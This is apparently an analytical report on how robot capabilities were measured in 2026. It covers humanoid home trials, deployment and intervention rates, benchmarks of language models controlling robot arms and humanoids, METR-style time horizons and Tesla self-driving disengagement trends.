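A robot got no credit for a partly finished task, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Each task had time limits, such as three minutes per towel. Figure used one fixed version of the policy per task in all 30 homes and, by its own account, had collected no data there. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the demonstrations of the three tasks. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

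Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning without specific training, but the term applies only to the homes and objects. Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore on demonstrations from other places, so the test does not show that the robot could do a fourth chore without further training.

If all 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points. But the trials took place in only 30 homes, roughly 14 in each, and some homes were probably easier than others. A modest correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home would widen the margin to about 7 points. The 48-point gap between the two policies is still too large to be explained by chance.

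Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, a rival company, pointed out that Figure's robots still failed almost half the time, according to 极客公园. Sunday had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, Figure's 62% would correspond to about 89% per towel. By the same reasoning, its 40% for toys corresponds to about 94% per toy. Much of the low overall success rate therefore comes from requiring many steps to succeed in a row, although an 11% failure rate per towel would still be a nuisance in a home.

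In the comparison, the human data made success in new homes several times more likely, so Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, went too far in taking the results as evidence that learning from demonstrations does not generalise. His standard is that a robot must work every time in a new place.

Criticism of the homes is fairer. 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats, and Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. Families' homes would have more clutter, pets and children. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one video in which a person hands the robot the basket and another in which folding four towels takes more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the four hours of footage that Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted cannot show the whole test unless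 much of it is sped up.

Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a predictable improvement as training data increases. It trained its policy on four amounts of Index data, each double the one before, and the policy's error in predicting the robot's next action fell each time. The first three results predicted the fourth very closely. But this error is an offline score of the kind that Cowling found to be a poor guide to success on a real robot. Figure compared success rates only with and without Index, and two points are too few to show that success rates follow a scaling law.

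### A faster sprint

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the best time for 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026, according to Understanding AI. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives a time of 8.64 seconds. Both times are faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds.

Sprint times are easier to compare from year to year than most robotics results because the distance is fixed and only the time is measured. The improvement is good evidence of progress in motors, balance and leg control. But a sprinting robot handles no objects and touches only the floor, which, as one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "doesn't do anything". Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies simple tasks in new settings, rather than feats of agility, as the biggest challenge in robotics.

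A sprint is also too short to test whether a robot can work a shift. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. The Conversation suggests measuring instead whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it recovers from its own mistakes, and how long it works before a person has to step in.

### Which placements have moved since February

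The case for a higher level is strongest for laundry folding. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that, two weeks after Epoch's review, Physical Intelligence described a trial with Weave Robotics in which a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's ran autonomously 92% of the time. The trial looks like a pilot deployment.

Bedroom tidying is a stronger case within its level and may be close to moving up to the next. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, and the Helix 2.5 trials provide success rates measured in unfamiliar homes. Paid work in homes has also begun. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoids. Whether this counts as a pilot of autonomous cleaning depends on how much of the work the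 robots do without remote help.

The case for upgrading kitchen cleaning, trash removal and cooking is weaker. When start-ups began testing humanoids in homes last summer, experts told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) that wider adoption would take years. Holson's second set of tasks, which remains unsolved, includes frying an egg and taking out the trash. Xingdong Era's faster work with a key doesn't change the placement for small objects either, because Epoch's task requires keys and locks the robot has not seen before.

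### What deployment figures measure

Working for paying customers provides evidence of a robot's reliability that a video can't, because somebody would soon notice if the robot kept failing. Dyna Robotics has some of the most detailed records. Its DYNA-1 policy folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. If interventions occur at a steady average rate, 24 hours without one shows with 95% confidence only that they are at least eight hours apart on average.

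In a separate commercial deployment, Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. One robot working around the clock would have had to fold a towel every 39 seconds. The napkin run averaged about 100 seconds per item, so Dyna probably used several robots or a much faster system. Readers cannot work out the speed without knowing the total robot-hours. The 99% pass rate does not measure how often people helped. Towels and napkins are also much more uniform than a family's clothes.

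Warehouse picking is the strongest example of robotic manipulation in regular commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows a wide variety of items at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such deployments are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. People still handle the items Vulcan cannot and bring Stretch to each container.

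A robot can be deployed successfully even if it transfers little of what it has learned to new objects. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot that fetched boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse, taking about 40 seconds for each. Galbot had to train the robot on every new product, though it said this took only five minutes and that newer installations were twice as fast. A company can make money from such a robot because the company controls which products are on the shelves.

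Robotaxis have a longer record. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024, and the service now runs in 11 cities. Mileage is useful mainly for calculating crash rates to compare with those of human drivers, since mileage alone would also rise if the company simply bought more cars. Understanding AI judges that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers within their service areas. Self-driving records are long enough to estimate trends, but they cover navigation and provide little evidence about manipulation.

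Counts of industrial robots are even less informative about AI. Most of these machines still run fixed programs, and Epoch's review leaves them out. Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy. A factory boom could double the number of industrial robots without any improvement in what robots can learn.

Shipment counts for humanoids have the same weakness. A robot counts the same whether it goes to a laboratory, dances on a stage or moves boxes in a warehouse, even if a person controls it all day. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research ranking from April, puts Unitree and AgiBot first for shipments but Agility Robotics' Digit first for commercial work, with more than 100,000 containers moved under a paid contract. Figure says it has built more than 350 of its latest humanoid and can now make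 one an hour. That is evidence of manufacturing capacity, which will matter if a good control policy is developed, but not of how good the current policy is.

### Why intervention rates would be better

An intervention rate is the number of times people have to help a robot per hour of work or per completed task. It measures a fleet's autonomy regardless of its size. Suppose one company runs 1,000 robots, each with a remote operator at the controls all day, and another runs 50 that need help once a week. The first has 20 times as many robots but has not automated the work.

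The 92% for Physical Intelligence's laundry trial is one of the few published figures of this kind. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% is about 38 minutes of human help. That could be one long repair or dozens of short interventions, which would place very different demands on staff. If remote operators supplied all the help, each could look after 12 robots at most, and fewer in practice because several robots would sometimes need help at once.

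Some of the human work is easy to leave out. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, gives the examples of an engineer who keeps restarting a robot, an operator who rewrites its instructions after it misunderstands them, and a building manager who arranges access before each run. Ando proposes that papers include a standard card listing the number and type of interventions, the time under teleoperation and the setup effort. Researchers would have to state on the card which of these they had not measured.

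Companies have little reason to publish these numbers. A high intervention rate could put off customers and investors, and because there is no agreed definition of an intervention, a company that counts every small correction looks worse than one that counts only emergency stops. PhAIL reports time between failures or assists, but only for one arm doing one kind of work. The definition matters more for home trials, some of which Understanding AI expects to rely heavily on teleoperation.

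Even an accurately reported intervention rate can fall without the robot improving, if the robot is given easier work. A laundry could stop giving it jeans, which Physical Intelligence's robots folded successfully 75% of the time, compared with 95% for T-shirts and shorts. A company running home trials can choose easier households. The robot maker 1X has said that families with young children cannot join its testing programme this year. To compare intervention rates over time, a monitor would also need to know the hours worked, the tasks attempted and the kinds of sites involved.

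## Language models that control robots

Robots can suddenly become more skilled even when nobody has built better hardware or recorded more demonstrations. A general-purpose language model may get better at reading images, writing code and planning for reasons unrelated to robotics, and those abilities become useful on a robot as soon as someone connects the model to it. A fairly simple program can do this by sending the model camera images and turning its answers into movements. When a better model comes out, the user can keep the program and switch models. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that robotic ability could improve faster than people expect because every robot with an internet connection becomes a potential tool for such a model.

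GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as the areas where the model leads, but not robotics. According to Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), people came to suspect that Astra was good at robotics from launch demonstrations in which it built three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission. The following week, an OpenAI employee posted a video of Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and improving it over several attempts. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, put Astra into his laboratory's existing robot software and wrote that every benchmark had reached about 99% overnight, according to 徐's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026).

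Some of Astra's skill may have come from robot data. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites a Nomura report that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of data on physical tasks. OpenAI may intend some or all of that data for later models.

According to Xu Huazhe, whose start-up tested Astra as soon as it became available, earlier models could bring the gripper close to an object but then made useless movements. Astra could pick up a chopstick lying on a table, turn it and hand it over. It still could not push things with the chopstick, stack boxes or fold clothes (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*).

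A steady improvement in precision can produce this kind of jump. Suppose a grasp works only if the gripper arrives within 1 centimetre of the right place, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The grasp then works 38% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises this to 68%, and halving it again raises it to 95%. For a task with five such movements in a row, the chance of success goes from under 1% to 15% and then to 79%, so someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes at first and then a sudden rise.

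### From motor torques to supervising a policy

How well a language model controls a robot depends on which decisions it has to make. At the lowest level, it sets each motor's torque, or twisting force, and adjusts it a fraction of a second later. A walking robot needs these adjustments continuously. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have Astra steer a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted only five seconds because the model could not keep up.

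An arm bolted to a table is easier to control because it doesn't fall over while the model is working. The model can also give the gripper's next position instead of choosing torques, and ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there (inverse kinematics). Astra usually controls arms this way.

One level up, the model writes a controller, a program that reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors. The program runs at full speed without the model, so the model's slowness matters only between attempts. Success depends heavily on the functions that the program can call. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports on a study in which models struggled when people had not prepared such functions for them. But with only basic functions, a system that generated several candidate programs and combined them matched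 or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

The model can also train a controller instead of writing one. It chooses the design of a small neural network and writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores each simulated attempt. The network learns by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, and then controls the robot.

At the highest level, the language model supervises a policy that someone else has already trained. It might send a walking policy commands to go forward and turn left, or check each movement a VLA proposes and accept, change or replace it. This arrangement is several years old. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes SayCan, an early system that chose suitable plans 84% of the time but could only combine skills the robot had already learned. More recently, language models have become useful at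 the lower levels too.

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how quickly the human share of the work of programming a robot can shrink. In *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams made up of eight employees with no expertise in robotics tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball, and the team that could use Claude needed about half as much time as the team that couldn't. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that newer models could do much of this programming largely by themselves, though they still had trouble moving the ball precisely.

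### Anthropic's Embody study

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels directly. In its benchmark suite, Embody, twelve language models controlled simple simulated machines, the Go2 robot dog, the G1 humanoid and a Franka arm. Nearly all of the testing was in simulation. For each interface, every model received the same fixed instructions, and most combinations of model and task got 35 trials.

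| Interface | What the language model supplies | Results by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor torques, or the gripper's next movement | 0% to 5.5% of arm tasks completed |
| Controller code | A program that reads sensors and drives motors | Several models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | The reward function, network and training schedule | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most competent walking-robot policies in four-hour sessions |
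| Supervising a policy | Walking commands, or corrections to a VLA's movements | At most 54 points out of 100 on navigation; far more arm tasks completed than under direct control |

The composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, the weakest model, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest. This is good evidence that newer models are better at this set of tests, although no model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The score leaves out the navigation suite and averages normalised results over very different machines and tasks, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview can do 39% of physical tasks.

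Berman and colleagues tested direct control of the arm on 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which VLAs already score above 90%. Each model made 200 attempts and was given camera images and force readings but no object coordinates. Mythos Preview succeeded 11 times, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. Opus 4.6 rarely finished a task, but it was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

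The main reason to be careful with the results for walking robots is that the models were too slow to control one in real time. Balancing takes roughly 83 decisions a second, and the models made between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out its next move. The scores estimate what these models could do if they ran much faster, but are weak evidence of what they could do with a real humanoid today. In the arm tests, the simulator kept running between decisions, so pausing did not inflate the 5.5% result.

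Language models succeeded far more often when supervising a VLA than when controlling the robot directly, but on LIBERO's standard tasks they all did worse than the VLA, MolmoAct, did alone. Mythos Preview lowered the success rate more than some weaker Claude models did because it kept overriding movements that would have worked. The same tendency helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to succeed in a considerable share of those trials, though each model had only 36.

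Berman and colleagues also ran a few trials on a real Go2, and the failures resembled those in simulation. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors by sight. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward the target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### The tests of autumn 2026

Embody came out two months before Astra, and its manipulation results were soon out of date. 机器之心 described a small test with a real robot arm in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals, 76% to 99% and 3% to 30%, are far apart, so even this small test shows that Astra was much worse at the precise task.

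The Chinese company SenseTime reported a similar split in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Astra got nearly perfect scores on several simulators but completed none of 11 plug insertions. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail 11 times in a row about 4% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably below 25%. Astra did put a pen in a holder, but this took more than four hours and cost $55.

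Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, began testing them on real robot arms in its laboratory in October, in a preview called AA-Robotics. A month later it moved to a simulated G1 humanoid with AA-Robotics-Sim, a set of ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The model practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then gets ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model learns from five attempts, which matters only to users who can let a robot practise first.

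GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, led with 71.0 points out of 100 and full success in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 57.5 points and 43 successes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores for playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine in any episode. The VLAs in RoboColosseum failed at similar chores on a real G1.

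*Robots' Last Exam*, which its developers opened to the public on 28 November, tests models on whole jobs. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the developers rebuilt workplaces in simulation, with equipment that behaves as its manual describes. For example, if a model holds a barcode at the wrong angle, nothing appears on the till. The exam gives the model a goal, such as a latte or a completed sale, but no list of steps. The first round has 16 workflows, and each model gets one attempt at each.

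The developers ran every workflow in two ways. In one, the model moves two grippers and a camera that float freely in space. In the other, it has to do the same work with the joints and wheels of a simulated two-armed robot. With the floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. With the robot's body, none of the nine models completed any. The model, workplace and job were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that controlling a body was a separate obstacle from working out what to do.

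Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is less certain. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split their six successes 5 to 1 or more unevenly about one time in six. GPT-6.2 Astra was well ahead in Artificial Analysis' test.

Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of 80 separate steps taken from such work, but only an eighth of the full workflows. When a step is tested separately, everything starts in the right place, but in a full workflow the model has to continue from the results of its own earlier steps. If the robot has packed the coffee too loosely, for example, the next stage will be spoiled.

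To check the simulator, the developers had Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. They adjusted the programs in simulation, then ran them unchanged on real robot arms. The programs succeeded in 85.6% of real trials, and the rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is evidence that the simulated physics is realistic for those three tasks, but it doesn't establish that a model able to make a latte in the simulator could make one in a café.

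### Better models and better interfaces

A language model can score higher at controlling a robot because the model improved or because the interface connecting it to the robot improved. Running the old and new models through both the old and new interfaces separates these effects cleanly. Few tests do this, but several hold either the model or the interface constant.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra with two interfaces on a two-armed robot belonging to Toloka, a data company. When Astra chose movements from camera images, it picked out the right object in 90% of trials. When it had to select ready-made motions from written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials, even though that version of the test was easier. Testing only the ready-made motions would have made Astra look poor at robotics.

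Giving a model one small tool can improve its control of a robot as much as a new generation of models does. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move across the gripper camera's image to look up the object at that point and its distance. Its success rate on a set of ten LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32%, a gain several times the difference between the best and worst models under direct control. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made hardly any difference, so extra information helps only in a form the model can use. Part of the improvement may also depend on the simulator, which supplies exact distances that a real robot would have to measure.

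机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reports that Astra performed worse when testers withheld information. RoboColiseum, a Chinese simulation platform unrelated to RoboColosseum, normally gives the model feedback on how far each movement ended from its intended position. Without this feedback, Astra's success rate on ten tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another comparison, removing the record of earlier moves reduced Astra's successes from four of four block layouts to two and doubled the running time to over two hours. Astra would pick up a block and then repeat much the same movement without placing it.

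There is also good evidence that the models themselves have improved. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene, older Claude models did better and newer ones did slightly worse. Evidently, the descriptions left out spatial details that the newer models had learned to get from the images.

The strongest evidence comes from a physical test that the robotics company XDOF ran twice, two months apart. Its Ember-0 benchmark has 16 tasks for a pair of robot arms, each tried 30 times, and six identical stations can finish all 480 trials in a day. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). If the trials were independent, the margin of error on the 21.6-point difference would be about 6 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier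 trials. The tasks and the type of robot were the same in both tests, but if XDOF improved the software between the model and the arms, that software caused part of the rise.

The same change to a robot's interface can help one model and hurt another. In Embody's navigation tests, replacing the robot's own view with a camera behind it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points, raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7. An evaluator who rejected that camera view after testing it only on Opus 4.6 would have underestimated Mythos Preview.

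Better models and better interfaces both improve what robots can do. A monitor can plan to test a new model on its release date, but anyone can find a better interface at any time, and it may work with models that people have been using for months. Testing with one fixed interface gives a fair comparison between models, but the result is a lower limit on what the newest one could do with better tools.

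### What a narrower view would have missed

Anyone who tracked only specialised robot policies would have missed much of what happened in autumn 2026. When a language model and a vision-language-action model (VLA) attempted the same task in RoboColosseum, the language model got further more often than the VLA did. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models held the first two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks. On precision tasks, the index had shown no measurable progress for a year, then rose sharply in three months.

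Tracking only language models would also have been a mistake, because two specialised policies still held the top places on RoboColiseum, just ahead of Opus 5.5 and Astra. In its general manipulation category, the specialised policies scored 63 to 66 points and the language models 39 to 47. The language models were better at following instructions and judging where things were, which fits Xu's account of what Astra could and couldn't do.

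Astra completed a fifth of XDOF's trials on real arms, but in September it was scoring close to 100% on several simulators. A monitor who saw only the simulator scores might have concluded then that manipulation was nearly solved. Much of the gap probably comes from the easier tasks in those simulators, since the best models also failed most of the workflows in Robots' Last Exam, which is simulated too.

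Success rates alone would not have shown how slow and expensive the language models were. In an NVIDIA test described by 定焦One, Astra succeeded in 66.3% of pick-and-place trials without fine-tuning and did better than π₀.₅, but it took 18.56 seconds per decision, compared with tens of milliseconds for π₀.₅. At that rate, the 30 decisions that RoboColosseum allows a language model would take more than nine minutes. Toropov's trials cost about $5 each, and Fable 5.2 took about five hours on average to get through a workflow in Robots' Last Exam.

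Some robotics founders think these limits give their companies a lasting advantage. Wang Qian of X Square Robot argues that a large model in a distant data centre cannot run a robot quickly or cheaply enough, so the industry will still need smaller models trained for physical work. A language model could also plan the task and leave the fast movements to one of these smaller models. Either way, time and cost can change a great deal without changing the success rate. If next year's model puts the same pen in the same holder in ten seconds for a few cents, its success rate on that task will look no different from Astra's.

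## Measuring the rate of progress

A success rate also cannot rise above 100%. Tracking progress over several years requires a measure that can keep growing and that means the same thing at every date. For software, the best-known candidate is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

### The time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI takes. METR gives each system a set of tasks that people have already timed, then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

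P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, the average slope is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

Suppose a robot has a horizon of one minute and a slope of 0.6. An eight-minute task is three doublings longer, so the exponent is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or about 14%.

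The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. By the same formula, this robot's horizon is about 12 seconds at 80% reliability and about a third of a second at 99%. Epoch AI made this point about the software results of early 2025, where the horizon was about an hour at 50% reliability but 15 minutes at 80%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

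### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by mouse and keyboard were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

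The only data from the physical world came from Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings, would take about 5.5 years. These figures are now out of date. By May 2026 the software tasks had become too easy for the best language models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

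METR calculated the driving figure differently because nobody has a set of timed driving tasks with a pass or fail for each. It took the average distance between disengagements, when a driver has to take over, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is 50% when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

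Fortune (2025) reported about 340 miles between critical disengagements that July. If half of those miles are in the city and half on the highway, they take 8.5 hours to drive, which gives a horizon of 5.9 hours. That is longer than the software horizons of the time, but the two aren't comparable because the driving horizon really measures reliability. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and a long drive is similarly made up of many short decisions that depend little on each other.

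Drivers may also switch the software on only where they expect it to work. The data leave out Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary figures and which METR thought was probably far ahead of Tesla. So 0.6 doublings a year was the pace of Tesla's consumer product, and the best self-driving systems may have improved at a different pace.

### Driving since July 2025

The data behind these figures come from Tesla owners who volunteer reports to the FSD Community Tracker. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver had to prevent something unsafe, such as running a red light. Roth extracted the tracker's records in June 2026 and reports them in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. The distance between critical disengagements was 128 miles for version 10.12.2, 208 for 11.4.4, 209 for 12.6.4, 395 for 13.2.9, and 1,950 for version 14 as a whole.

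Roth's fitted trend doubles every 0.97 years. This is faster than METR's estimate, but about half the weight in the fit falls on the newest figure, and METR did not limit its count to critical disengagements. A steady doubling rate also hides uneven progress between versions. There was no gain from 11.4.4 to 12.6.4, then more than two doublings in the 13 months after 13.2.9 came out.

One early release, version 14.1, appeared to average 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but the figure fell sharply when more people got the software. Roth found that the peak came from a small group of early users who had unusually few disengagements. A single event can halve the average for a new version, and this problem gets worse as the software improves because there are fewer events to count. In 76% of the tracker's records for version 14, the driver had no critical disengagement.

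Crash data point the other way. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a critical analyst, argues that FSD's miles per collision have worsened. City driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles in about a year, but that shift probably explains only a little of the decline. If FSD crashed once per 200,000 city miles and once per million highway miles, the new mix would lower its average miles per collision by about 9%. Drivers may also pay less attention as they come to trust the software, in which case crashes could rise while disengagements fall.

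Unsupervised cars have still driven too few miles to establish a trend. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that comes only from Tesla. Even if it is accurate, zero incidents in 380,000 miles shows with 95% confidence only that notable incidents are at least 127,000 miles apart on average.

### Whether human time predicts difficulty for a robot arm

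A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. This isn't always true. Epoch AI cites a calculation that would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR found that a video's length hardly affected the success rate on questions about it, so it left the video benchmarks out of its main analysis. It excluded any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25.

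Manipulation may fail this test too. Putting a key in a lock takes a person a few seconds, and walking across a park takes ten minutes, but a robot may find the key much harder. Precision is one reason. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated arms to put a square peg in a hole and varied the clearance, P, in millimetres. Their fitted curve for the number of demonstrations, N, needed to reach 50% success is

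log₂ N = 8.59 / (P − 2.35) + 7.62,

taking logarithms to base 2, which their coefficients imply. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the curve gives about 430 demonstrations. With 4 millimetres it gives about 7,300, or 17 times as many, for a movement that would take a person a few seconds either way. As the clearance approaches 2.35 millimetres, the number grows without limit. That floor belongs to the whole system rather than the task, and Xu and colleagues lowered it by adding a camera on the wrist.

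Some tasks are hard for a robot because they must be done quickly. *Roboclock* (2026), a set of time-limited tasks, gives a reference time of 1.69 seconds for catching a test tube after it starts to tip.

*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% on tasks of this kind in real time, 23.3% when only a tenth of its computing time counted against the clock, and 46.1% when only a hundredth did. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time.

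The gap between separate steps and full workflows in Robots' Last Exam suggests that length matters for some physical work. A time horizon might therefore work for jobs in which each step depends on the one before, even if it fails for manipulation in general. To find out, researchers could time people on a wide range of tasks, run several policies on the same tasks and fit the slope. With a slope of 0.25, the robot with a one-minute horizon would complete an eight-minute task 32% of the time instead of 14%, and human time would predict difficulty poorly. METR lists a test of this kind on RLBench's simulated tasks among its possible future experiments.

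### A trend measured on real robot arms

The most direct trend for manipulation so far covers only four months. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier language models on a real pair of YAM arms. The models attempted six tasks, including stacking bowls and capping a pen, 20 times each. Each attempt allowed at most 40 moves and earned partial credit for completed stages. Among models that set a new record on release between July and October 2026, the average score doubled every 53.9 days (95% interval 36.1 to 59.5 days).

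If any one record-setter is left out, the estimate stays between 44.3 and 61.1 days. The success rate also doubled in about two months in XDOF's separate test on real robot arms, which gives the estimate some support. The rapid improvement is probably real, though GPT-6 Astra graded the videos for Leet and colleagues and was also one of the models they tested.

The doubling time can't be used for a long forecast, because the best score was 48.4%, so one more doubling would take it to 97% and a second is impossible. The doubling time also can't be compared with METR's, which are for the length of tasks. Most models kept making progress until they ran out of moves, so the score partly measures how efficiently they used their 40.

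The results are another reason to doubt that the time a task takes a person shows how hard it is for a robot. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials. Standing two bottles upright would take a person about as long, but in 180 trials the models stood up one bottle in six trials and never stood up both. The bottles were so far from the robot that its arms were almost fully stretched, which left few ways to grip and turn them.

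Speed and cost improved as well. The best rate rose from 12.4 completed stages an hour to 54.4 in 57 days, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38. But the speed record came from GPT-6 Astra on a premium "ultrafast" service. On the ordinary service it completed 31.5 stages an hour, which is 2.5 times the earlier best rate rather than 4.4 times. The cheapest model was much slower than the fastest one, and the model with the highest score was the slowest.

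### Other ways to express progress

Each of the main alternatives to the time horizon suits a different stage of development.

| Measure | A recent figure | Main difficulty in following it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Time or distance between failures | 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for Tesla's version 14 | Failures become too rare to count, and the conditions change |
| Speed relative to a person | 13.8% of human speed for π₀.₅ in PhAIL | The person's speed depends on the remote-control equipment |
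| Demonstrations needed for a new task | About 50 for 83% success, according to Generalist | Each developer chooses its own tasks |
| Share of unfamiliar homes handled | 56% of Helix 2.5's trials across 30 homes | Few homes, and no agreed definition of "handled" |

Time between failures is a useful measure of progress once a robot does a job regularly. For a job that no robot can yet do, it stays close to zero until robots are almost good enough. Speed has a similar limitation, since it can only be measured on tasks that the robot sometimes finishes.

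The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task can show progress earlier, and it directly affects how fast robots could spread to new jobs. The best-known figures come from the company Generalist, which said in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model averaged a 99% success rate on several tasks with about an hour of robot data for each. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported a success rate of 83% on ten tasks after five minutes of data for each, and 59% after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds.

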